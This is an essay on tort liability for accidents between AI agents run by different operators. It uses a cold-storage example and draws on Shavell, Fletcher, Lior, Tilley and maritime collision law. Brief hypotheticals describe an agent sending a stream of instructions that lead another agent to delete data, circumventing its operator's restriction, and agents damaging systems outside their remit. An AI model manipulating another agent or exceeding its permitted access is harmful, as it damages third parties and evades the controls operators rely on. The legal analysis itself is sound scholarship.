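Under strict liability, the wholesaler buys the check once the ice-cream maker's loss reaches $60,000, or three quarters of the total loss. If the wholesaler has nothing to lose itself, strict liability makes it weigh the whole cost of the accident. But strict liability weakens the ice-cream maker's incentive to buy a similar check. If the ice-cream maker stood to lose $70,000, the check would save it $3,500 with no liability and only $500 under strict liability.

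Shavell gives an example in which one user always loses $25,000 and the other $20,000. Under strict liability, the first bears $20,000 and the second $25,000, although society loses $45,000. He concludes that strict liability still resembles no liability, because the two parties bear half the total loss on average under either rule. That is a fair description when the losses are close, but when they are far apart, strict liability greatly changes who has reason to take care, which the average doesn't show. Strict liability would be a clear improvement if the party with little to lose could also prevent the accident cheaply.

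### Which harms between agents cancel

The last row of the table describes an agent that damages a passive target. If the wholesaler's agent overwrites a database that the ice-cream maker had left in storage, only the ice-cream maker suffers a loss. It owes the wholesaler nothing, so strict liability works as it does in an ordinary one-sided accident. This is true even though the ice-cream maker also runs an agent, as long as that agent played no part in the damage.

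The break-in at Hugging Face was also one-sided in this sense, even though both companies suffered losses. OpenAI had to deal with exposed secrets and pay for an investigation, but its own agents had caused those problems. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have owed OpenAI nothing, and OpenAI would have borne both companies' costs.

Strict liability also doesn't cancel out merely because two operators harm each other at different times. Suppose the wholesaler's agent sometimes melts the ice-cream maker's stock, and on other days the ice-cream maker's agent spoils the wholesaler's fish. Even if the damages are equal over a year, the wholesaler gets the full benefit of testing its own agent's commands, because testing reduces what it pays without reducing what it receives. The cancellation affects precautions that protect both parties at once, such as the check on calendar updates.

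A bystander's claim does not cancel either. If the wholesaler's agent alone ruins the florist's delivery, the wholesaler pays her whole loss and she pays nothing back. Suppose instead that both operators' agents cause the clash in the calendar, which costs the florist $30,000 and each operator $40,000. If the operators split her compensation equally, each bears $55,000 of the $110,000 total. The check would then save the wholesaler $2,750, which is more than the $2,000 it would save if the florist had no claim but less than the check's $3,000 price. If the wholesaler had to pay the florist's whole loss, the check would save the wholesaler $3,500, and the wholesaler would buy it.

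In this example, the florist's claim strengthens the operators' incentives, but the operators' strict-liability claims against each other do not, and those claims could still cost both of them a good deal in legal fees. Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, asks why the law does not hold both injurer and victim strictly liable, and argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on how much risk people expose each other to.

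### Why negligence still leads to care

Under negligence, payments depend on who was careless, so they do not cancel out. Suppose a court would treat the check as part of the wholesaler's due care, and the ice-cream maker has taken due care. If the wholesaler skips the check, it bears its own expected loss of $4,000 and must also pay the ice-cream maker's. It receives nothing from the ice-cream maker, which was careful. If the wholesaler buys the check, it bears only its own expected loss, which falls to $2,000.

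The next table gives the wholesaler's expected yearly cost under each rule, including the $3,000 for the check. Each firm again stands to lose $40,000.

| Rule | With the check | Without the check | Does the wholesaler buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $5,000 | $4,000 | No |
| Strict liability, no defence | $5,000 | $4,000 | No |
| Negligence | $5,000 | $8,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability with contributory negligence | $5,000 | $8,000 | Yes |

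Strict liability works here when the law adds a contributory-negligence defence, because a careless wholesaler then loses its own claim but must still pay the ice-cream maker. Arlen finds that both rules lead each party to take due care whatever the other does, even if damages are somewhat less than the full loss. She contrasts this with Diamond's conclusion that negligence without a contributory-negligence defence is not efficient.

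Neither rule ensures that a firm uses its agent only when the benefits exceed the total cost. Suppose the wholesaler saves $6,000 a year in staff time by letting its agent book delivery slots, and the ice-cream maker gains nothing from this. With the check in place, the total cost is $7,000: $3,000 for the check and $4,000 in expected losses to the two firms. This exceeds the saving, so the wholesaler should go back to booking by hand. But under negligence, the agent costs the wholesaler only $5,000, so it keeps using the agent.

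Strict liability with a contributory-negligence defence leads to the same choice. When the two losses are equal, a careful wholesaler pays for the ice-cream maker's loss but recovers its own, so it bears half the total. The rule therefore has no advantage over negligence in this case, although it does in one-sided accidents.

The cars in Shavell's model follow the same pattern. If the law requires the safer $31,000 car, users buy it. Another 1,000 miles in that car causes expected losses of $625, but a careful user bears only $312.50 and so travels too much. Shavell also doubts that courts could set good standards for everything that affects safety, including how cars should communicate with each other to avoid accidents. A court judging the calendar accident would have a similar problem if it had to decide what an agent should check before accepting an update from another agent.

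### Paying the state instead of the other party

Shavell's remedy is strict liability with damages paid to the state, which applies the fine he suggested in 2002 to both parties. After a collision, A would bear a $25,000 loss and pay the state another $25,000 for the harm to B, and B would do the same. A collision would then cost each of them $50,000, so the safer car would save A $1,250 and A would buy it. A would also drive another 1,000 miles in the $30,000 car only if the trips were worth at least $750.

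Together the two users would bear $100,000 for an accident that did only $50,000 of harm. Each still makes the right choice, because each ignores what the other pays and compares the cost of a precaution with the total harm it would prevent.

Under this rule, a clash in the calendar example would cost the wholesaler $80,000. Its expected yearly cost would be $7,000 with the check and $8,000 without it, so the wholesaler would buy the check. It would also stop using its agent for a job worth only $6,000. Unlike negligence, the rule would not require a court to decide which checks a careful operator should make. Shavell's argument also applies to accidents that don't involve cars and to parties doing different things, because each party faces the right incentives as long as it bears every loss from an accident it is involved in.

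The idea dates back at least to 1968, when Vickrey's *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance* separated two questions that lawyers usually treat as one: how much the people who cause an accident should pay, and how much the people it injures should receive. Vickrey saw no reason for the two amounts to match. He argued that each party to a two-car accident should pay the full cost of the accident, whoever was at fault, with no reduction for the party's own injuries, so together they would pay twice that cost.

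Vickrey's argument assumes that if either car had stayed at home, the accident would not have happened and no other accident would have replaced it. He admitted that this is not always true, since a defective car or a bad driver may be an "accident looking for a place to happen", and some drivers become more careful in heavy traffic.

He also had some evidence on how far the doubling holds in practice. In a model like Shavell's, doubling everyone's mileage quadruples the number of collisions, so additional traffic causes accidents at twice the average rate. Records from Californian freeways in the early 1960s put it at 1.46 times the average rate on four-lane roads, 1.51 on six-lane roads and 1.60 on eight-lane roads. These figures counted accidents without measuring their cost, but they suggest that the right total charge for those roads was closer to one and a half times the losses than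 to twice. A legislator setting such a charge for AI agents would need to know how quickly accidents increase as more agents interact.

Other economists later reached similar conclusions. According to Shavell, in the introduction to a 1970s analysis of liability rules, Jerry Green remarked that having injurers pay the state would lead to the best level of care. Finsinger and Pauly (1990) proposed "double liability," in which each party pays a fine equal to the other's loss and nobody receives compensation. They also examined how the rule works for people who dislike risk and for accidents with more than two parties.

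### Objections to paying the state

Shavell responds to the objection that victims would go uncompensated by saying that they could insure themselves, which he considers cheaper than compensating them through the courts. Figures that Vickrey cited in 1968 support the claim about cost. Less than 45 per cent of American car liability insurance premiums reached injured people, and the rest went on commissions, expenses, profits, court costs and lawyers' fees.

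Insurance could weaken the incentives again if its price did not reflect the risk. Vickrey complained that car owners treated their premiums as a fixed cost, because another trip hardly changed what they paid. Shavell expects insurers to charge for self-driving cars by distance and by risk per mile, which they could easily observe. To preserve operators' incentives, premiums for AI agents would have to rise when an operator gave its agent more work or ran a less reliable one.

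Insurance does not satisfy supporters of corrective justice, who would say that the wholesaler still owed the ice-cream maker a remedy after paying the state. Keating's *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* (2000) cites Arlen's 1990 article as an example of the opposing economic approach, which treats damages as a penalty for carelessness and leaves victims to insure themselves.

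The state would also have to find out about accidents. Under ordinary liability, a victim who reports an accident may receive compensation. If the money went to the state, both parties would save by not reporting the accident. In the calendar example, each firm would avoid a $40,000 payment. Shavell thinks this problem is manageable for self-driving cars, because electronic systems will record their movements and the state can require reports from those systems. He is unsure about extending the rule to other kinds of accident, partly because people could hide them more easily. AI agents may also leave detailed logs, but the operators who would have to pay often hold those logs.

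Another difficulty is that the wholesaler and the ice-cream maker are neighbours who could agree on precautions, whereas Shavell assumes that the parties are strangers, as most road users are. If the two had to pay the state, a clash would cost them $160,000 in total. A precaution that cost $6,000 and reduced the yearly chance of a clash by five percentage points would save them $8,000 on average, so they would buy it, even though it would save society only $4,000. They would also have too much reason to stop using their agents.

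With no liability at all, the same two firms could solve the original problem themselves by splitting the price of the $3,000 check. The check saves each of them $2,000 a year, so both would come out $500 ahead. Paying damages to the state therefore suits agents that interact by chance on the open internet better than agents whose operators already do business with each other.

In *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Wagner calls the proposal "so outlandish that its appeal to lawmakers is highly improbable". He finds it easier to imagine a legislature abolishing ordinary liability for such accidents and replacing it with public fines. He also questions the theory, arguing that if efficiency required victims to go uncompensated, liability systems would have developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years.

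Wagner is probably right about the politics, but the cancellation arithmetic is sound. When two parties suffer equal losses and each fully compensates the other, neither bears more than half the total. Wagner's historical argument would be stronger if losses cancelled out this way in all accidents, but many accidents harm only one side. A negligence rule also leads both parties to take care even when both suffer losses. Shavell thinks his rule may bring modest gains where injurers suffer little harm, because strict liability with a contributory-negligence defence already works tolerably well there.

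Liability rules may also be able to control activity levels while still compensating victims. Schweizer (2024), in *Liability for Accidents between Road Users whose Activity Levels Are Verifiable*, proves that if drivers' choices can be verified, every rule meeting a certain compensation requirement is efficient. He considers this assumption especially easy to meet for autonomous vehicles. A similar approach for AI agents would need reliable records of how much each operator's agent had done.

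## Whether operators who impose risks on each other deserve less protection than bystanders

A liability rule can give everyone good incentives and still be unfair to whoever bears the loss. The law professor George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that fairness depends on the risks that injurer and victim impose on each other. If those risks are about equal, the victim should recover only when the injurer was at fault. If the victim faced much more risk than it imposed, it should recover even from a careful injurer. On this view, a florist with no agent has a stronger claim against the wholesaler than an ice-cream maker whose agent could do the wholesaler just as much damage.

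### Fletcher's argument from equal security

Fletcher starts from the premise that everyone has a right to roughly equal security from harm. He models this on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that each person should have as much liberty as is compatible with equal liberty for others.

The next premise is that people who expose each other to about the same risk are equally secure, so none of them has grounds for complaint when ordinary conduct leads to an accident. Fletcher writes, "If we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving," and he says the same of pilots who share airspace and neighbours who keep pets.

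Someone who faces "a risk greater in degree and different in order" than the risks she creates has less security than other people. A homeowner does nothing to endanger the aircraft overhead, so Fletcher thinks its pilot or owner should pay for damage on the ground even if the pilot was careful. Compensation makes up for the homeowner's lost security. A court need not ban flights that society may still want, but their usefulness does not justify making the homeowner bear the loss.

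Fault still matters among people who share a risk. A careless driver creates more danger than ordinary drivers do, so Fletcher treats negligence as another way of imposing an unequal risk. An ice-cream maker whose agent poses as much danger as the wholesaler's could therefore recover only if the wholesaler was careless.

Fletcher used two old cases to show that judges had long followed this principle without stating it. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay, although only his contractors had been careless. If the reservoir had been in textile country, among many other mills and dams, the owners would all have put each other at risk of flooding, and Fletcher would have required proof of fault. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a captain sensibly kept his ship tied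 to a dock during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The ship's owner had to pay because a dock poses no similar danger to ships. If two ships had tied up to one buoy and scraped against each other, neither owner would have had to pay the other unless he was at fault.

A victim's right to compensation does not settle who must provide it. Fletcher would excuse an injurer who acted under compulsion or could not have known of the danger. He cites a company whose blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. The court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody would have anticipated that reaction. An operator might argue that nobody would have anticipated its agent's strange behaviour either. But Fletcher points out that people who blast rock usually know the characteristic risks of blasting. Likewise, an operator that lets an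 agent control a building's cooling knows that the agent may switch off the wrong unit, even if nobody can predict when or why.

### Lior's application to AI

Lior (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Liability, Nonreciprocal Risks and Network Theory*, uses Fletcher's principle to argue for strict liability when AI harms people. AI systems communicate much faster than humans, repeat actions without stopping and work on many platforms at once. Lior argues that this greater activity exposes people to risks they do not impose in return, even when the systems' operators take due care. Her examples include bots that spread fake news and algorithms that trade shares at high speed.

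Network theory, the study of connections between separate items, is meant to show where the risks are unequal. It represents each person or AI system as a node and each relationship as an edge between two nodes. A map of the cold-storage building would have an edge from the wholesaler's agent to the florist's cooling unit but none back. Edges would run both ways between the wholesaler and the ice-cream maker. Lior (2021), in *The AI Accident Network*, expects such maps to help courts decide who should be liable and which rule should apply. Lior develops this into a general case for strict liability when AI causes harm, while acknowledging that Fletcher's principle was heavily criticized when it appeared.

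The 2019 argument is about harm to humans. Its premises lead to a different result when both sides run similar agents, because neither side is then much faster or busier than the other. Two trading firms with similar algorithms expose each other to similar sudden losses, so Fletcher would require proof of fault. An investor who places a few orders a year by hand imposes no comparable risk on either firm and would not have to prove fault. Lior also mentions bots that flood one another with traffic to knock systems offline. Strict liability isn't needed for these attacks because they are deliberate, and Fletcher already treats an intentional blow as a sharp increase in risk aimed at one victim.

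Lior also argues that strict liability is better than negligence at limiting how much injurers use their systems. Fletcher would reject this as a reason for strict liability, since he thinks a judgment's effect on future behaviour is irrelevant to fairness. But Lior's argument can still hold when both sides run agents, unless both firms suffer losses in the same accident and their payments cancel out.

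### Cases on the border between operator and bystander

Suppose the wholesaler's agent can control every cooling unit in the building and adjusts them hundreds of times a day, while the ice-cream maker's agent only reads a thermometer. Both firms are operators, but only the wholesaler endangers the other. Under Fletcher's principle, the ice-cream maker therefore gets the same protection as the florist. So would Hugging Face, whose agents only defended its own systems. Protection depends on how much danger an agent creates rather than how advanced it is, and a crude program with access to every unit may impose more risk than a sophisticated agent confined to one room.

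An online shop that runs no agent is also close to a bystander, because it cannot harm a visiting agent's operator in the way the agent can harm the shop. Unlike the florist, the shop can cap requests and keep backups. This affects whether the shop was contributorily negligent, but not whether it must prove the operator's fault, because being able to protect itself does not mean that it endangers others.

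The shop's position would be weaker if it had agreed to serve agents and earned money from their orders. Alan Sykes, a legal scholar, makes a related point about *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a chemical leaked from a tank car in a railway's yard and the railway sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner rejected strict liability. Sykes thinks Posner could have reached that result more comfortably by reasoning that the railway had assumed the risk, because it belonged to the same contractual chain as the manufacturer and engaged in the same activity. A shop that chooses to serve agents for profit resembles that railway, even though it has no agent of its own.

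An agent may also contact another operator's agent uninvited. Suppose the ice-cream maker's agent only keeps a stock list, and the wholesaler's agent sends it a stream of instructions that lead it to delete the list. Fletcher says that a victim's right to recover depends on what the victim was doing when injured and on the risk that the defendant created. Since the ice-cream maker's agent was doing nothing dangerous to the wholesaler, the ice-cream maker should recover without proving fault.

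But Fletcher judges ordinary drivers as a group, without comparing the danger each one posed at the moment of a crash. An operator that lets its agent exchange instructions with strangers has arguably joined a similar group. The operator has not joined it if it told its agent to obey only the operator's own staff and the wholesaler's agent got around that restriction.

The ice-cream maker's agent, once misdirected, might go on to spoil the florist's flowers. The ice-cream maker could then plead compulsion, as in Fletcher's example of a cab driver who jumped out of his moving cab to escape an armed man, leaving it to roll towards pedestrians. The plea would be much weaker if the ice-cream maker had ignored an obvious security hole. Even if the plea succeeded, the florist would still have a right to compensation, which she could seek from the wholesaler.

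The hardest case is a person whose assistant acts without his noticing. Suppose a phone assistant rearranges its user's grocery deliveries overnight, and the supermarket's agent responds by charging him for ten orders. He is an operator in the sense that the assistant acts for him. But Fletcher bases the lower protection of drivers partly on the idea that they waive some of their own security by choosing a riskier activity. Someone who doesn't know that his assistant deals with other agents hasn't made that choice.

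The supermarket could point out that the user's ignorance doesn't make his assistant any safer for others. But one household's assistant can rarely do a supermarket as much harm as the supermarket's agent can do to the household, so he should still usually recover without proving fault. If his assistant did harm someone, he might be excused for not knowing what it was doing, as courts have excused dog owners who had no reason to think their dogs were vicious. A user who set up the overnight schedule himself could hardly rely on that excuse.

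In all of these cases, whether the victim runs an agent is a poor test of how much protection the victim deserves. A court following Fletcher would have to find out whether the victim's agent could have done comparable harm in the same dealings, and whether the victim chose to take part in them.

### Whether courts could compare the risks

Fletcher admitted that such comparisons are difficult. The risks from a dog and a neighbour's cat presumably offset each other, but he was unsure about those from a car and a bicycle, or from someone playing baseball in the street and someone hunting quail in the woods behind his house. He also could not say whether everyone in a community must use crop-dusting planes before the risk counts as shared, or whether half is enough. One solution is to treat a risk as unequal for anyone who does not take part in the activity. Fletcher saw that this conflicts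 with his claim that the risks of different activities, such as keeping a dog and having barbecues, can offset each other.

Tilley objects in *Just Strict Liability* (2022) that Fletcher never says how large the difference between two risks must be. Lior mentions a similar criticism, that the result depends on which analogy a judge happens to choose and how novel the activity is.

AI agents raise the same difficulty. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of melting $100,000 of ice cream, while the ice-cream maker's agent makes ten booking errors a year that cost the wholesaler $100 each. Each firm expects to lose $1,000 a year because of the other. But the ice-cream maker faces a small chance of a large loss, while the wholesaler faces frequent small losses, and Fletcher's phrase "different in order" does not make clear whether the two risks offset each other.

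Agents' logs and permissions could help a court estimate how often each agent acted and what it could access. Such information isn't available for most dogs and cats. The court could use Lior's maps to organise the evidence from logs and permissions. However, the number of connections between two agents doesn't show how much harm one could cause the other through them, and someone still has to decide which harms are alike.

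Fletcher replied that negligence is less precise than it looks, because courts weigh the costs and benefits of a risk only after leaving out consequences nobody could foresee. The point has some force for AI agents, whose failures are often hard to foresee. But in a negligence case, a court can usually focus on one precaution and the harm it would have prevented. To apply Fletcher's principle, it would have to compare everything the two parties might have done to each other before it knew whether fault mattered. Legislatures can avoid much of this work by fixing the categories in advance, as some statutes on aircraft and spacecraft do.

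### Shavell's objection to sparing common activities

American courts generally impose strict liability on an activity only if it is uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats an activity as common if a large share of the community engages in it. Even a single company's activity can count as common if its power lines or gas pipes run throughout the community. If AI agents became that widespread, a court could deny strict liability to the florist as well as to the ice-cream maker.

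Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the second condition. If strict liability would make a blasting firm train its workers better, it would do so however many other firms were blasting. Exempting common activities from strict liability also does more harm than exempting rare ones, because common activities cause more accidents. An earlier draft, *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (2018), reports that no other country appears to have this restriction. French courts have applied strict liability even to driving since a 1930 case in which a delivery truck struck a girl.

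Before the restriction appeared in 1938, opponents of strict liability often argued that people had in effect agreed to bear many risks in return for the benefits of industry and for not having to pay when they accidentally harmed others. That bargain could suit two firms that both profit from agents. The florist gets much less from it, since she has no agent whose accidents she might otherwise have to pay for.

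Fletcher's principle partly supports the restriction, because uncommon activities usually impose unequal risks. Shavell replies that many common activities do too. Railways and gas companies endanger ordinary people who pose no comparable danger to them, so by Fletcher's own reasoning they should be strictly liable. By the same reasoning, firms that use AI agents should be strictly liable to the florist, who does not use them, even if most firms in the city do.

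Shavell also disputes the claim that people who share a risk should have to prove fault. Identical farmers, for example, might burn off their fields, with fires sometimes spreading to a neighbour's land. Each farmer loses $500 a year to other people's fires, and a $100 precaution by each would prevent all of these losses. The precaution might be something a court cannot easily observe, such as asking others to help put out stray flames. Under negligence, the farmers could skip it without being held liable, and each would lose $500. Under strict liability, they would each spend $100 and lose nothing, leaving every farmer $400 better off.

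Fletcher could answer that his principle concerns fairness, not total costs. But if every farmer gains equally from strict liability, it doesn't seem unfair to anyone.

The example depends on each fire harming only the neighbour. Fletcher says that strict liability between people who share a risk merely replaces the risk of loss with the risk of having to pay. For incentives, that is roughly right when two aircraft collide and both sides lose equally, but it is wrong for the farmers, because each fire harms only one side. Shavell's draft leaves out crashes between two motor vehicles, largely because both often suffer harm. His objection therefore applies best to operators when one agent damages a system that did nothing, and when a court can't see the injurer's most useful precautions.

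Shavell expects pedestrians to look after themselves under any liability rule because they don't want to be hurt, but he concedes in the draft that this reasoning doesn't apply when only property is at risk. Operators mostly stand to lose data, stock and money, so a promise of full compensation could make them neglect precautions that courts can't check. That is a reason to be cautious about giving them the same strict liability claim as a bystander.

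### Tilley's view that delegation is itself a wrong

Tilley rejects the comparison of risks altogether. She argues that people owe each other human attention, which means noticing who is nearby, understanding the situation and adjusting in time to avoid harm. Someone who hands a task entirely to something that cannot pay such attention, such as dynamite or an algorithm, has given up the chance to take care. Tilley considers this a wrong even if the machine is efficient and usually safe, and she would apply strict liability when it causes injury. She would apply negligence if AI only assists a person who stays in control.

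In one of Tilley's examples, the victim is a business. In 2015, the Associated Press published an automated story saying that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71 per cent since the start of the year. The price had doubled, but the software misread a seven-for-one stock split, and no editor checked the story before publication. Tilley would hold the news agency strictly liable for any resulting harm. But she would apply negligence to the Detroit police who arrested the wrong man after a facial-recognition match, because officers decided what to do with the match.

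On Tilley's view, the wholesaler wrongs the ice-cream maker by leaving the cooling entirely to an agent, whether or not the ice-cream maker also runs one, so the ice-cream maker would have the same strict liability claim as the florist. In four studies by Kugler, Solan and Darley, a substantial share of participants, depending on the situation, held careful people responsible for accidents between strangers. This suggests that many people would accept liability without carelessness, although it doesn't show that the participants shared Tilley's reasons.

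Tilley's comparison with dynamite is weaker for current AI agents, which can read a message asking them to stop and can change course in response. She could still object that the operator has withdrawn its own attention, however capable the agent that replaces it. But that objection is less convincing when it comes from an ice-cream maker that has done the same to the wholesaler.

Tilley's distinction between assisting and replacing people could also reward token supervision. If a wholesaler's employee had to approve every change outside its own room, the wholesaler would be liable only for negligence, even if the employee approved hundreds of requests a day without reading them. She recognises that people trust automated systems too much, and suggests that juries may come to treat inattentive supervision as a fault in itself.

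She accepts one limit that restores much of the difference between operators and bystanders. If a community has embraced a technology, delegating tasks to it is no longer a wrong, and victims must prove fault. This is also part of her answer to Shavell, since she thinks the community has accepted cars and any reduction in their use should come from elected lawmakers rather than judges.

But Tilley warns that widespread use of AI may be poor evidence of acceptance, because pedestrians can't choose streets without self-driving cars. She applies this limit to whole communities, not to each pair of parties, but her reasoning also fits the cold-storage building well. The wholesaler and the ice-cream maker chose to run agents to save money, while the florist had no say in whether her neighbours' agents could reach her cooling.

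## How the law of ship collisions divides losses by fault

Ships put each other at similar risk, and in most maritime countries an owner whose ship is hit can recover only from someone at fault. The rules come from the Collision Convention, a treaty signed in Brussels in 1910 and reproduced in full in Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1910). It governs parties who have no contract with each other and may both suffer losses, which may also be true of the operators of two AI agents. Trümper (2012), in *Collision at Sea*, reports that the leading European maritime nations had all ratified it, but that Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, where owners had registered almost 40 per cent of the world's tonnage, had not.

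### What the 1910 Convention provides

Article 2 covers collisions that happen by accident and collisions whose cause remains in doubt. In both cases each owner bears its own loss, even if one of the ships was at anchor. American courts reach the same result, and *Before and After United States v. Reliable Transfer* (Barnes, 1978) describes two hurricane cases that show how they distinguish accident from fault. In one, a houseboat broke loose in Hurricane Betsy and caused damage nearby, but nobody was at fault because its owner had secured it properly. In the other, a barge broke loose, and an appeal court rejected the owner's defence of accident because the owner should have moved the barge before the storm arrived.

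If only one ship is at fault, Article 3 makes its owner pay for the whole loss. If both are at fault, Article 4 divides the loss in proportion to each ship's fault. If the court cannot measure each ship's share of the fault, it divides the loss equally.

Article 6 abolishes all legal presumptions of fault, so a claimant must prove the damage, its cause and the other side's fault. Trümper adds that a court may still infer fault from the circumstances. Before the Convention, English law treated a ship that had broken a navigation rule as at fault unless the circumstances had made the breach necessary. The US Supreme Court went further in *The Pennsylvania* (1873), holding that a ship in breach must show that its breach could not have contributed to the collision. In that case, the *Mary Troop* had rung a bell in thick fog when the rules required a foghorn.

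US courts still apply that presumption, except to collisions that the Convention governs. UK P&I Club's *Jurisprudence on Interpretation of the 1910 Collision Convention* summarises a 2007 American appeal about the *Tricolor*, which sank with its cargo in the English Channel after another ship turned into it. The parties agreed that the Convention applied, but some argued that the presumption was only procedural. The court held that the presumption could determine who was liable, so Article 6 displaced it.

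Under Article 13, an owner is also liable if its ship's bad manoeuvre damages another ship without touching it, for example by forcing it aground. Trümper reads these articles as together preventing member states from introducing strict liability for the collisions they cover.

### Turning two claims into one payment

Suppose two ships collide. Owner A loses $600,000 and its ship is 80 per cent at fault. Owner B loses $200,000 and its ship is 20 per cent at fault. A owes B 80 per cent of B's loss, which is $160,000. B owes A 20 per cent of A's loss, which is $120,000. After setting one debt against the other, A pays B $40,000.

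A ends up bearing $640,000 and B $160,000, which are 80 and 20 per cent of the $800,000 total. If f is A's share of the fault and the two losses are L<sub>A</sub> and L<sub>B</sub>, A's net payment is always

f(L<sub>A</sub> + L<sub>B</sub>) − L<sub>A</sub>.

A negative result means that B pays A.

English courts divided such losses equally, whatever the degree of fault, until the twentieth century, and American courts did so until 1975. Under that rule, with these figures, each owner would bear $400,000, so B would pay A $200,000 even though A was four times as much to blame.

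Making each operator strictly liable for the other's losses would be even harder on B. Carey's *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* (2023) quotes the maritime lawyer Nicholas Healy on a fishing boat that is 20 per cent to blame for colliding with a supertanker. If each owner had to pay for all of the other's damage, the fishing boat's owner might owe a great deal and the supertanker's owner very little.

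| Rule | Net payment | A's final loss | B's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Proportionate fault | A pays B $40,000 | $640,000 | $160,000 |
| Equal division | B pays A $200,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Strict liability both ways | B pays A $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |

### How equal division gave way

Equal division goes back to the Rolls of Oléron, a sea code from about 1150. If a moving ship struck one at anchor, the owners split the damage, provided the moving ship's crew swore they had not done it on purpose. The code's reason was that an owner who expected full compensation might leave an old, decayed ship in the path of a better one.

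By the nineteenth century, English courts were using equal division for a different purpose, to share losses between two ships that were both at fault. In *Hay v. Le Neve* (1824), the House of Lords overturned a Scottish court's division of the damage by degree of blame and ordered equal shares, although one ship was two-thirds to blame. The US Supreme Court adopted the English rule in 1855, partly because it thought the rule would encourage care on both sides. But by the end of the century, the leading maritime nations of continental Europe had switched to dividing losses in proportion to fault, and Britain did the same in 1911 to give effect to the Convention.

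American judges sometimes softened equal division while it lasted. If one ship had been grossly careless, they might overlook the other's minor fault and make the first ship pay for all the damage. Judge Learned Hand, who had written the *Carroll Towing* formula for negligence, wanted to abandon equal division, but only the Supreme Court or Congress could do so.

The Supreme Court got its chance in a case about the *Mary A. Whalen*, a small tanker that ran onto a sandbar off New York on a windy night in December 1968. The Coast Guard had failed to keep a breakwater light working. The captain had a chart, radar, a searchlight and a lookout, but he guessed at a new course without finding out where he was. The trial court found the Coast Guard 25 per cent at fault and the tanker 75 per cent, but the existing rule required it to make the government pay half the damage.

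In *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.*, Stewart (1975) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that owners should share losses in proportion to fault, and equally only when they are equally at fault or a court cannot fairly measure the difference. Other maritime nations had measured degrees of fault for decades, although defenders of the old rule said this was too hard. Stewart also rejected their claim that equal shares made cases easy to settle, because a slightly careless owner had an incentive to go to trial in the hope that the judge would overlook its fault. The old rule also encouraged owners to shop for a favourable court, since on the figures above, A would have received $200,000 under American law but paid $40,000 under the Convention.

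Stewart also thought that proportionate shares would encourage care better than equal ones. Under the theory of comparative fault, this argument is weaker than his argument about fairness, because a careful owner pays nothing under either rule. But a court can find some small fault in almost any ship's conduct, especially if the law presumes that a minor breach contributed to the collision. An owner who expects to pay half the losses for a trivial lapse has less to gain from avoiding serious ones.

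### Cargo owners and injured people

Article 4 also determines what outsiders can collect, depending on what they have lost. Suppose A's ship was carrying a merchant's coffee, and the collision ruins $100,000 of it. Liability for property is several, so the merchant can claim only $20,000 from B and must claim the other $80,000 from A. The merchant may never get that $80,000, because contracts of carriage often excuse a shipowner from paying for cargo lost through bad navigation, and the Convention does not alter those contracts.

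If the collision instead injures a passenger who suffers a $100,000 loss, liability is joint and several, so she can collect the full amount from B, which can then seek $80,000 from A. Her luggage falls under the rule for property, so she may be able to recover from B only a fifth of the price of her suitcase.

The United States never accepted the rule for cargo, and Barnes reports that opposition to it was one reason the country stayed out of the Convention. An American court would let the merchant recover the whole $100,000 from B. *The Collision Convention 1910*, a paper by the former Australian federal judge Rares, proposes abolishing the cargo rule everywhere.

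All these outsiders have to prove that someone was at fault, though other parts of maritime law protect some of them more strongly. According to Carey, shipowners are strictly liable for marine pollution and injuries to passengers. People on a coast fouled by oil are in much the same position as the florist in the cold-storage building, because they run no ship and pose no danger to the tanker.

### How a court arrives at 80 and 20 per cent

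At 05:39 on 13 March 2021, two bulk carriers, *Kiveli* and *Afina I*, were more than eight nautical miles apart off southern Greece and heading almost straight at each other. Twenty-two minutes later, *Kiveli*'s bow hit *Afina I*'s side at a right angle. The ships stayed locked together for 20 days, and each owner sued the other.

The court in *Monford Management Limited v Afina Navigation Limited* (Bryan, 2025) had unusually full evidence. It had sound recordings from both ships' bridges, their radar displays for every minute, and their courses and positions for every 15 seconds. A master mariner, someone qualified to captain a merchant ship, advised the judge on seamanship.

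When two power-driven ships meet head-on, each must turn to starboard (right). *Kiveli*'s chief officer was keeping watch alone because the master had given the lookouts the night off. Microphones picked up what sounded like a video of a child laughing, and later the officer singing softly. He made two small turns to port (left). Seven minutes before the collision, *Afina I* flashed a signal lamp, then began turning to starboard and called by radio. *Kiveli*'s officer answered that he was turning to port. *Afina I*'s officer told him not to, but he turned anyway. The ships would have missed each other if *Kiveli* had held its course or turned to starboard.

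Bryan compared how blameworthy each ship's faults were and how much they contributed to the collision and the damage. English lawyers call the second measure causative potency. *Kiveli* had kept a poor lookout, missed the danger and made the turn that was the main cause of the collision. Its officer also admitted that he had been willing to pass at a distance he knew was unsafe. *Afina I* had turned the right way but too late, and an earlier turn would have reduced the risk.

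The court weighed the faults rather than counting them. Under earlier decisions, a ship that creates a danger usually bears more of the blame than one that reacts badly to it, and a deliberate fault may weigh more than an omission. The judge then decides how many times as much at fault one ship was as the other. Bryan found one ship four times as much at fault, which gives a split of 80 and 20 per cent.

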